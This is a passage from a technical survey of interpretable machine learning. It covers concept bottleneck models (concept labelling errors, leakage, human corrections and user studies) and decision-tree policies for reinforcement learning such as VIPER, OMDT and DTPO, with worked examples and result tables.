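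A stronger backbone also weakens the test. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the bird comparison with a network already trained to recognise the same 200 species. Random concepts then scored 68.9% at an NEC of 5, well above the label-free model's 53.5% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.8%. Training has probably arranged that network's features by species, so a few well-chosen random sums of those features are enough to identify a species. An accuracy at a fixed NEC therefore means little without the score for random concepts on the same backbone.

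### How often the labels are wrong

The bird photographs have human labels, so Srivastava and colleagues could check the detector's accuracy. Averaged over concepts, the detector found 97% of the cases where a concept was present, but only 72% of its "yes" labels were correct. At those rates, it would mark roughly 135 photographs for a concept present in 100, and 38 of those marks would be wrong. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 kept the share of correct "yes" labels between 71% and 72%, while the share of true cases found fell from 99% to 87%. Srivastava and colleagues consider the effect of the false labels minimal, mainly because the trained model is accurate and the images that most strongly activate its concepts look right.

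VLG-CBM introduces another kind of error by querying the detector only for concepts on the list for the image's own class. If GPT-3 lists black wings for crows but not for another black bird, every photograph of the other bird gets the label "no" for black wings. A concept on only one class's list can be "yes" only for that class, so the concept layer can learn it by recognising the class. The labels therefore leak class information, and limiting the NEC doesn't prevent this, because one such concept per class would be enough to identify the class.

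Zhao and colleagues use the same rule in their model, PS-CBM, and one of their experiments suggests that it matters. They varied how many concepts each class could have to itself. Accuracy rose sharply when the number went from zero to one and levelled off after two. Concepts for distinctive features, such as a zebra's stripes, would produce this pattern, but so would concepts that detect the class itself rather than a feature of it.

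Scoring with CLIP has its own errors. Rao and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve the images that match each attribute's name from a set of scene photographs with human-labelled attributes. Of the images that either CLIP or the human labels matched to an attribute, 22% were matched by both.

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the fixed confidence threshold with one that carries a statistical guarantee. They also use GPT-3 and Grounding DINO, and they judge the set of concepts kept for a picture by three losses:

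- *Discriminability* is 1 minus a ratio: the summed CLIP similarity between the picture and the kept concepts, divided by the same sum for all concepts of the other classes.
- *Coverage* is the average distance in meaning from each concept on the class's list to the nearest one kept.
- *Diversity* is 1 minus the summed differences in meaning between the kept concepts, as a share of the same sum for the whole list.

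The user sets a limit α for each loss. For each loss, the method then uses N calibration pictures that it did not train on to find the highest confidence threshold at which the average loss is at most α − (1 − α)/N. With α = 0.2 and 10,000 pictures, that is 0.19992. The method applies the lowest of the three thresholds. This technique, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the expected loss on a new picture is at most α if the new picture and the calibration pictures are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

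The guarantee does not cover whether the labels are true. Keeping another concept never raises any of the three losses, even if the concept is not in the picture, so the limits ensure that the method keeps enough concepts. Only the confidence threshold removes false labels, and raising it did not make the detector's labels more reliable on the bird photographs. Li and Huai also report a discriminability loss of 0.68 on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the ten classes have lists of similar length and the similarities are all of similar size, the lowest possible loss is about 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, which comes from keeping every concept.

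The model's accuracy is less in doubt. It classified 75.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM, and got 25% right on its worst species, compared with 20%. The gain on the worst species came from pasting image patches of rare concepts into other training pictures. Without this step, accuracy on the worst species stayed at 20%.

### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

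A concept list written in advance may contain things that the backbone cannot detect. Rao and colleagues reverse the order in their model, DN-CBM: they look for concepts that CLIP already represents and then find words for them. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each list of features as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. For a feature list a, training minimises

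‖reconstruction of a − a‖² + λ₁ · (sum of the dictionary strengths)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a large set of web images, without labels. They named each dictionary vector after the word whose CLIP encoding was closest to it, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. They then used the strengths as concept values for several tasks, with a new linear head for each. In one example, the concepts "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the answer "ball pit".

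Accuracy was close to that of a linear classifier on the raw CLIP features: 72.9% against 73.3% on ImageNet, 53.5% against 53.4% on Places365, and 67.5% against 70.3% on CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues later obtained similar results with the same method: 73.1% on ImageNet and 68.6% on CIFAR-100. However, the method uses 8,192 concepts for 1,024 features, and the autoencoder is trained to preserve everything in those features. The concept names play no part in the predictions, so wrong names would not lower the accuracy.

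The names therefore have to be tested separately. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that activated a concept most strongly and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The discovered concepts scored clearly higher on both questions than CLIP's original units. But concepts whose vectors matched their words less closely had less consistent images. Some concepts had no meaning that people could recognise, and others were consistent but had the wrong name.

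Part of the problem is that the vocabulary contains only single words. Two concepts were named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary fixed the names. When Rao and colleagues instead removed the original word, the concepts became "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a well-known bridge of each kind. The worst examples involve birds. Zhao and colleagues show one explanation whose leading concepts for a bird are "landing", "Worcestershire" and "wings", and another that includes "Debian" and "Turkmenistan". They chose these examples to show the advantages of their own model, so the examples don't indicate how common such names are.

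### Getting by with fewer concepts

PS-CBM is designed to keep the concept set small. It uses the language model GPT-4o to generate concepts from each class's name and a few of its images. It then merges concepts that respond to nearly the same images and shares each concept among the classes it applies to. Zhao and colleagues compared it with earlier designs on 11 data sets, all with the same CLIP backbone. The means below are calculated from their results for each data set, because the averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 2.3 points.

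| Method | Concepts (average) | ImageNet | Birds | Mean of 11 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | – | 72.6% | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Label-free | 718 | 67.5% | 58.6% | 72.2% |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 72.1% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 73.1% | 66.6% | 76.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 65.7% | 68.0% | 75.8% |
| PS-CBM | 545 | 74.0% | 70.1% | 78.4% |

PS-CBM beats the classifier without concepts by about two points on average. Both are linear classifiers on the same features, and the one without concepts is unrestricted, so it could in principle have learned the same rule. The advantage must therefore come from how the two models were trained. The concept labels may have led PS-CBM to a rule that works better on new images, or the baseline may have needed more tuning. PS-CBM's lead on ImageNet is 1.4 points, but it shrinks to 0.7 against the 73.3% that Rao and colleagues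 cite for the linear classifier.

About a dozen concepts can be enough to classify text. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to tag each training text with topics, then group similar topics into concepts. They add the concepts to the bottleneck one at a time, most important first, alongside a temporary residual. When the residual's share of the decision stops falling, they treat the concept set as complete and remove the residual. On a set of news articles, 11 or 12 concepts gave 90.6% to 91.1% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the unrestricted model. On medical abstracts, a harder task, 10 to 13 concepts gave 57.5% to 59.2%, compared with 62.7% for the unrestricted model, so the stopping rule evidently does not guarantee a complete set.

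All these methods draw up a pool of candidates and then select from it. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, argue that a small fixed pool may lack the right concepts, while a large one takes a lot of labeling. Their method, BC-LLM, instead uses a language model to propose concepts during the search and to determine their values from the data. The search is Bayesian, so it weighs each set of concepts by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. For example, if one set is three times as plausible as another under the language model's prior, but the second makes the observed labels twelve times as likely, the second is four times as probable overall.

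Feng and colleagues prove that this procedure can yield valid statistical conclusions even when the language model is miscalibrated and sometimes hallucinates. They report that it outperformed other interpretable methods on images, text and tables, and that it also outperformed unrestricted models in some settings. The procedure still requires labelling, however. If the language model has to label every training example for each concept tested, testing 100 concepts takes 500,000 labels with 5,000 examples and 100 million with a million examples.

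## Correcting a prediction by editing its concepts

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the output. In the cardinal example, the encoder gave 0.9 for a red body, 0.2 for a striped breast and 0.7 for a crest, which led to a score of 1.15 and a probability of 0.76. Suppose the bird is actually brown and only looks red in the evening light. A birdwatcher can correct the model in three steps:

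1. She inspects the concept values and notices that 0.9 for a red body is wrong.
2. She sets that value to 0 and leaves the other two alone.
3. The head recomputes the score as 0 − 0.20 + 1.05 − 1.50 = −0.65, which gives a probability of 0.34.

The answer changes from "cardinal" to "not a cardinal". The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may make the same mistake on the next photograph taken at dusk. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) mentions one remedy, a memory that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar inputs.

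Editing is less direct if the head receives logits, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to its 5th percentile in the training data for "no" and its 95th for "yes".

### What perfect corrections achieve

Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of correcting concepts by replacing predicted values with the true ones from the test labels, which simulates a person who never makes a mistake. They corrected the knee findings in a fixed order chosen using separate data. Correcting two findings cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, whereas the choice of training scheme had changed the error by less than 0.02.

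The training scheme mattered more once corrections began. The independent model started out slightly worse than the other two but had the lowest error after all ten corrections. This fits its training, since its head learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply.

On the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, so the answer to "What colour is the wing?" set every wing-colour concept at once. They asked these questions in random order and needed several answers to get a large gain. Corrections again helped the independent model most. They also worked better on a joint model that passed probabilities to its head than on one that passed logits, although the probability version was less accurate before correction.

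With enough corrections, accuracy on birds approaches 100%, but the concept labels are set per species, so a person who supplies all of them has in effect named the species. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear classifier given all 112 true concepts identifies every bird correctly. Accuracy after the first few corrections is therefore a better test of the model.

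### Choosing which concept to check

Checking 112 concepts takes a long time, so the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept. The simplest picks the most uncertain one, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another picks the concept whose true value would be expected to change the output most:

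expected change = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the current output, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the outputs if the concept turns out to be false or true. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the cardinal model, the two rules give:

| Concept | Value | Distance from 0.5 | Output if false | Output if true | Expected change |
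|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.042 |
| Striped breast | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.017 |
| Crest | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.050 |

Both rules would put the question about the crest first. The uncertainty rule would put the red body last because the encoder was confident about that value, even though it was wrong. The other rule would put it second because a mistake there would change the answer.

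Correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked well on the bird task, so confident mistakes must be fairly rare there. Shin and colleagues halved the error with 12 corrections in this order, compared with 43 in random order. Twenty corrections reduced the error by more than 16 percentage points when chosen by uncertainty, but by less than 4 when chosen at random. When one answer corrected a whole group of concepts, halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups by uncertainty and 11 in random order.

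On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs, the expected-change rule again worked best, but its lead over random choice was smaller. The rule needs more computation because it runs the head 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the birds, but this is still little compared with an expert's time. Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when concentrated on the hardest photographs than when divided equally.

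### Getting more from each correction

In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction changes only one concept. If a user says that a warbler is mainly yellow, the model does not raise its estimate that the crown is yellow too. The *stochastic concept bottleneck model* of Vandenhirtz and colleagues does. It treats the concept logits as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, and its encoder predicts both their means μ and their covariances Σ, which describe how the concepts vary together. When a user changes the logit of concept i to ηᵢ, the mean for every other concept j becomes

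μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) · (ηᵢ − μᵢ)

Suppose red bodies and crests have a covariance of 0.5 in the cardinal model, and each has a variance of 1. The birdwatcher's correction lowers the logit for the red body by 4.4, from 2.2 to, say, −2.2. The logit for the crest then falls by half as much, 2.2, which lowers its probability from 0.7 to about 0.21. The predicted probability of a cardinal drops to about 0.20, compared with 0.34 in the ordinary model.

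The update helps only if the correlation holds for that particular bird. A young cardinal may have a crest before it turns red, in which case the correction would make the crest estimate worse. Tests on the bird photographs probably understate this risk, because species-level labels remove the variation within each species.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, added the covariances to a trained bottleneck model without retraining the rest. They also tried training this extra module on examples with a random set of concepts already corrected. In the test on birds, they corrected the most uncertain concepts first and summarised each model by the area under its correction curve, which amounts to its average accuracy across 0 to 112 corrections.

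| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Average over the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 95.5% | 120 min |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 136 min |
| Stochastic module added later | 68.4% | 96.8% | 12 min |
| Added later, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 235 min |

The differences look small because all four models are nearly perfect over much of the curve. An average gain of 1.3 points could mean a lead of about 14 points for ten corrections, which would matter a great deal to a user, or a lead of 1.3 points throughout. The curves show that both added modules responded to corrections much faster than the ordinary bottleneck. For the first few corrections, though, the module trained without corrections lagged behind the model trained from scratch. Training with corrections added only 0.2 points to the average and took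 about 19 times as long. When the added module is switched off, the model gives exactly its original predictions. This is useful for medical software, which may need official approval.

Training with corrections matters much more when a model has a side channel. Marcou and colleagues gave a stochastic bottleneck only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, plus a side channel of unnamed units whose values also shift when a user corrects a concept. With 500 unnamed units and ordinary training, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged because the head could rely on the side channel. Adding a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, which penalizes errors that remain after correction, made the model respond strongly to corrections with either 20 or 500 unnamed units.

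With 20 units, the model's accuracy rose from 68.2% with no corrections to over 90% after all 22 concepts were corrected, or about one point per correction. A linear classifier that received only the 22 true concepts reached 84.9%, so the model was combining the corrections with information from its unnamed units. Concept embedding models already train with random corrections, so when Marcou and colleagues used one for comparison, they relied on that training instead of the extra loss term.

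### When corrections make predictions worse

A correct edit can lead to a wrong answer if the concept value also carried leaked information. In the earlier coin example, a value of 0.8 meant that the first coin showed heads and the second showed tails, so the model correctly answered "yes". A user who confirms heads by raising the value to 1 erases the information about the second coin, and the answer becomes "no". Koh and colleagues saw a milder effect on the knee data. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concept labels little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

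Corrections also increased the average error on SkinCon when Shin and colleagues trained the models sequentially or jointly, whichever rule they used to choose which concepts to correct. They suspect that the concepts leave out too much and that the uncorrected values contained leaked information. In their experiments with artificial data, correcting every available concept still left an error of about 13% when half of the relevant concepts were missing.

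Users can also cause errors by marking features they cannot see as absent. If a bird's wing is out of view, setting "black wing" to 0 makes the model treat the wing as not black. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The more hidden features they set to 0, the more errors the model made, eventually over seven times as many as before. Koh and colleagues had avoided the problem by correcting only visible features.

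With species-level labels, a user's truthful correction can lead to a wrong prediction. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts but some have white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. Shin and colleagues found that the model could misidentify a black tern with a white belly unless it wrongly registered the belly as black. They warn that majority voting could be unfair to people if the concepts include race or gender.

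Leakage is a particular risk when new inputs differ from the training data. In a concept embedding model, the vector that the head receives after a correction is still computed from the photograph. If the photograph is unlike anything in training, the vector may contain misleading information that the correction cannot remove. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). It does not arise in a bottleneck that passes only yes/no values, because a value corrected to "yes" is the same for every photograph.

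The people who correct concepts also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of bird concepts correctly and overrules the encoder whenever the two disagree. The encoder gets about 3 in 100 concept values wrong, so reviewing 100 values at random would leave about 10 errors where there had been 3. Reviewing 100 values on which the encoder was right only 60% of the time would reduce 40 errors to about 10. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Pugnana and colleagues describe a model that learns when to ask a person who may be wrong. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that gain more from correct edits also lose more from incorrect ones.

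### Do people make better decisions?

Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people in two online experiments. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The researchers assigned participants to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that they could switch on and off. They chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten. Participants' accuracy was:

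| Items | No help | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| All sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

People who could edit concepts had 1.65 times the odds of answering correctly for emails, and 1.98 times the odds for sparrows, compared with people without help. They were also about three points more accurate than the model alone.

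The evidence that concepts help more than a bare answer is much weaker. For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. For sparrows, only the two kinds of help that included concepts improved accuracy significantly over no help, but they were not significantly better than the answer alone. Concepts did help people resist bad advice in one comparison, on emails that the model misjudged. Participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. The group that could edit concepts showed no significant advantage on these emails.

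Bogani and colleagues base their case for editing mainly on the people who used it. About a third of those who could edit concepts never did. When the researchers excluded them, accuracy on sparrows in the editing group rose to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more careful, and the other groups still included their less engaged members. The researchers think this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. However, the exclusion raised the odds ratio relative to no help in both experiments, from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails, which weakens their argument.

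They attribute the better results on sparrows to a less familiar task and more clear-cut concepts. Another possible reason is that perfect concept corrections could have removed every error on sparrows but improved overall accuracy on emails only slightly. Given the true concepts, the sparrow head classified all 59 test photographs correctly, while the full model reached 81.4% with its own concept estimates. The email head reached only 93% with true concepts, compared with 92.3% for the full model.

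Participants changed 33% of the sparrow model's wrong concept values and 5% of its right ones. At those rates, a bird with one wrong concept out of six would receive on average 0.33 corrections and 0.25 new errors. For emails, the rates were 22% and 9%, which would give 0.22 corrections and 0.45 new errors. Some of these edits were probably experiments, because the instructions invited people to explore how the answer would change. The email concepts were also hard to judge. Two of the researchers agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% for sparrows.

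The instructions may also explain part of the benefit of concepts. Participants who saw concepts received a list that described each feature, named the species it suggested and showed in pictures where to look. The other participants saw only three example photographs of each species. The list could have taught people to identify the sparrows without any help from the model. Ruling this out would have required a group that received the list but no model.

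Seeing the model's mistakes may make people less willing to follow it. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, participants who could see the concepts but not edit them tended to reject correct answers more often when more of the concepts were wrong. Participants who could edit the concepts did not show this tendency. Those who made edits rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on one question, whether it could outperform a novice.

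The experiments covered only two-way choices with six concepts, and the participants were not specialists. In the sparrow experiment, the researchers used only photographs that showed every relevant feature. They had to exclude 38% of the people they recruited, most often for failing attention checks in the group without help. They filled the last places by assigning people to particular groups instead of at random, but the results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 recruits.

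Simulated correction curves leave out most of these difficulties. They assume that somebody checks the concepts, recognises the wrong ones and never changes a right one. They also count corrections but not the time people spend inspecting values that turn out to be right.

Earlier user studies were smaller. Bogani and colleagues discuss one by Furby and colleagues (2025), in which 13 people per group played Blackjack with help from a bottleneck model. Editing concepts seemed to help, particularly when the model was less accurate, but players had to set yes/no concepts with a sliding scale. In a study by Das and colleagues (2023), with 15 people per group, concept-based explanations helped people play two games better later, without assistance. Those players could not edit anything, so the study is evidence about teaching. Furby and colleagues also tested people with expertise in dermatology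 on a realistic image task, but no group worked alone or saw only the model's answer, so it is unclear from the results whether editing concepts helped the experts.

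## Decision trees as policies

A classifier learns from examples with known answers, but an agent has only its rewards. In CartPole, the reward measures how long the pole stayed up, not whether moving left at step 40 was a mistake. Neural network policies often learn from rewards by a *policy gradient* method. The agent tries actions, estimates which ones turned out better than expected, and adjusts each number in the network slightly to make those actions more likely. This method is hard to apply to a decision tree because very little in the tree can be adjusted slightly.

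Suppose a tree tests whether the pole's angle is above 0.05, and the agent has recorded angles of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09. Raising the threshold to 0.06 changes none of its actions in those states, so these records can't be used to tell whether the change would help. Raising it to 0.10 reverses the action at 0.09. The choice of variable is just as abrupt, since a test uses either the angle or the speed, never a mix of the two.

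Changes near the top of a tree are especially disruptive. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new test there can send states to leaves that were fitted to other situations. The agent then acts differently and reaches different states, so its earlier data describe situations it may no longer meet. An ordinary tree learner avoids this problem because its data set stays fixed.

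### Imitating a trained network

One solution is to train a neural network first and let it supply the missing answers. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the network's *Q-values*, where Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy afterwards. V(s) is the return from following the network's policy straight away. VIPER repeats five steps:

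1. Run a policy in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to a weight w(s).
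5. Fit a tree to this set with an ordinary greedy algorithm.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in any round.

The first three steps come from an older algorithm, DAGGER. They are needed because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these mistakes lead it to states the network would never visit. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover.

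The weights are VIPER's addition:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's weight is the return lost by taking the worst available action instead of the best. In a pole-balancing task, the two actions might have Q-values of 80 and 79 when the pole is nearly upright, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, they might be 80 and 10, which gives a weight of 70. The second state then appears about 70 times as often in the training set, so the tree is more likely to choose the right action there.

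Bastani and colleagues use a simple corridor to show that an agent that makes fewer mistakes can still earn less reward. The best policy walks left and turns down at one particular spot to collect the largest reward. An agent that always goes left errs only at that spot but collects nothing. One that always goes right reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

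For an idealised form of the algorithm, the extracted policy's return provably falls short of the network's by at most roughly T·ε, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the average weighted error. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to trees, because greedy tree algorithms are not the kind of learner it assumes.

In the Atari game Pong, the weights made the trees much smaller. The highest possible score is 21, and the table gives the smallest tree that reached each score:

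| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

These counts include leaves, so a tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves. Gaining the last point, from 20 to 21, makes VIPER's tree six times as large. Marton and colleagues found that the weights made little difference for small trees, where a simplified version of VIPER performed about as well.

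Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check and did not limit them to a size that people could read, but their checks show one advantage of the format. In a simplified, single-paddle Pong, a 31-node tree had a perfect average score over 50 games. An automatic prover still found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this particular fault, so copying the network into a tree had introduced it. The researchers located the bad action, added one test at the top of the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

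### Computing the best tree of a given size

The performance of VIPER's tree is limited by its teacher, and a teacher that performs well may still be the wrong one for a small tree to copy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* notes that the extracted tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher network well. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to copying the teacher's actions in states that the tree's own policy never reaches. In their example, an agent crosses a 12-by-12 frozen lake with holes in it and sometimes slips sideways. The best unrestricted policy often passes through the right side of the lake. VIPER used some of the small tree's few leaves to copy the actions there, although an agent following the tree never went that way, and too few leaves remained to avoid the holes on the left.

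Their alternative, OMDT, does not use a teacher. It states the search for the best small tree as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and passes it to a standard solver. The main unknown, x(s, a), measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The solver maximises

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

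where r(s, a) is the expected reward. The visits must be consistent with the environment, so for every state s

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a)

The left side counts departures from s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts arrivals from every state s′ by every action a. Further constraints make the policy a tree: each inner node has exactly one test, each leaf has exactly one action, and x(s, a) must be 0 unless the leaf that s reaches holds action a. The solver therefore scores each tree by the return it would achieve as a policy, including the effect of each test on which states the agent visits. As it runs, the solver finds better trees and lowers an upper limit on the return of any tree of that size. When the best tree's return equals this limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size can do better.

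Vos and Verwer evaluated trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves, on 13 small environments. In the results below, returns are scaled so that 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of an optimal policy. Each run could take up to two hours.

| Environment | States | VIPER | OMDT | Solver finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
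| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Stock ordering | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | No |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | No |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | No |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |
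| Tiger chasing antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |

By the OMDT paper's count, small trees came close to optimal in 8 of the 13 environments. The other five results probably overstate how much performance a small tree loses, because the solver ran out of time on all of them. On tic-tac-toe, OMDT scored 0.43, but VIPER found a tree of the same size that scored 0.80, so at least that difference was due to the search and not the size limit. In the seven environments where the solver finished, the best small tree lost at most 5%.

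The XOR environment rewards the agent for following a rule like the one in the coin example, where no single test helps at first. VIPER scored only 0.34 there because it uses a greedy tree learner.

In 3D navigation, a robot crosses a 5 by 5 by 5 grid in which each cell has some chance of destroying it. OMDT's 7-test tree performed as well as a 68-test tree from dtcontrol, a program that converts a given policy exactly into a tree. The larger tree reproduces one optimal policy in every state, so its size is a poor measure of how complex a good policy has to be.

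OMDT needs a complete list of the environment's states, rewards and transition probabilities, which most reinforcement learning problems don't provide. Its running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the optimization problem. The 4 by 4 lake took two seconds, while tic-tac-toe produced about 61,000 unknowns and 218,000 constraints and did not finish.

### Growing and refitting trees on reward

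Other methods train the tree directly, using only the agent's experience. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, start with a single leaf that covers every state. Each leaf stores an estimated Q-value for every action, and also keeps estimates for the two new leaves that each possible test would create. The estimated gain from a test is

share of steps that reach the leaf × average rise in value after the split

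If the agent reaches a leaf on 40% of steps, and adding a test there would raise the value by 2 on 60% of those visits and leave it unchanged on the rest, the gain is 0.4 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.48. The algorithm adds the test only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly between splits and returns to its starting value after each one, which favours the most useful tests.

An earlier method by Larry Pyeatt splits a leaf whenever its Q-values seem to come from two different groups of states, even if the best action is the same in both. On a task in which a robot drives to a goal around obstacles, Pyeatt's trees averaged 194 nodes and a mean reward of −76, while the trees of Roth and colleagues had 20 nodes and a mean reward of −19. With settings chosen for small size, the latter had 7 nodes and a mean reward of −27. Most of that drop in reward came from one failed run out of ten,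 and the other nine averaged −18.8. The experiment shows that earlier trees were needlessly large, but Roth and colleagues did not compare their trees with a neural network, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost by using a tree instead. Their algorithm also never removes a split, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the environment instead of the learner. The agent can take extra actions that test whether a variable is above some threshold, and it must choose its action in the original task from the test results alone. Any policy for this new environment is equivalent to a tree, so a neural network can learn it by ordinary methods. According to Marton and colleagues, the added tests make the learning problem harder and limit the method to very simple tasks.

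DTPO, which Vos and Verwer published in 2024, repeatedly refits the whole tree. The agent follows its current tree for 10,000 steps, and a separate neural network helps to estimate which actions turned out better than expected. If moving left in some state had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well, the target probability might become 0.6. The algorithm then fits a new tree to all the targets and keeps it if it improves on the old one. The gradient is used only to change the targets, so it doesn't matter that the tree's thresholds have no useful gradient. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action, and the neural network is discarded.

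Vos and Verwer compared DTPO, VIPER and two kinds of neural network on 17 environments, with at most 16 leaves per tree. They report that a tree did better than both networks in four environments, but the margins are so small that these are better described as ties. In CartPole, for example, the best tree scored 493.8 and the best network 492.6. The trees lost most clearly in harder control tasks. When the cart had to swing the pole up first, the best tree scored 444 and the best network 599. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the scores were 0.86 and 0.98.

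Neither tree method was better overall. VIPER copies a deep Q-network (a network trained to estimate Q-values). In 3D navigation, this teacher never reached the goal, so VIPER scored 0 while DTPO scored 49. On the 12 by 12 lake, the teacher learned well and VIPER scored 0.62, compared with 0.15 for DTPO. VIPER's result on the lake suggests that its wasted leaves matter less when the tree can have 16 leaves instead of 8.

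### Soft trees and what is lost in hardening them

A *soft* decision tree divides each decision between both branches at every node. The node computes a weighted sum of all the input variables and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which sets the share that goes to one branch, and the rest goes to the other. Every leaf therefore contributes to the action, and the output changes smoothly with the weights, so policy gradients work as they do for a network. But such a tree is hard to read, because every test mixes all the variables and every decision uses all the leaves. Researchers harden it after training by keeping only the most important variable in each test and sending each state down a single branch at each node.

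Hardening can change what the agent does. Suppose a soft tree has one test and two leaves. The first leaf gives "move left" a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.1. In some state, the test assigns a share of 0.55 to the first leaf and 0.45 to the second. The soft tree moves left with probability

0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375

so it usually moves right. The hard tree sends the whole decision to the first leaf and usually moves left. In a larger tree, such reversals can occur at every level, and each one takes the agent to states for which training did not prepare it.

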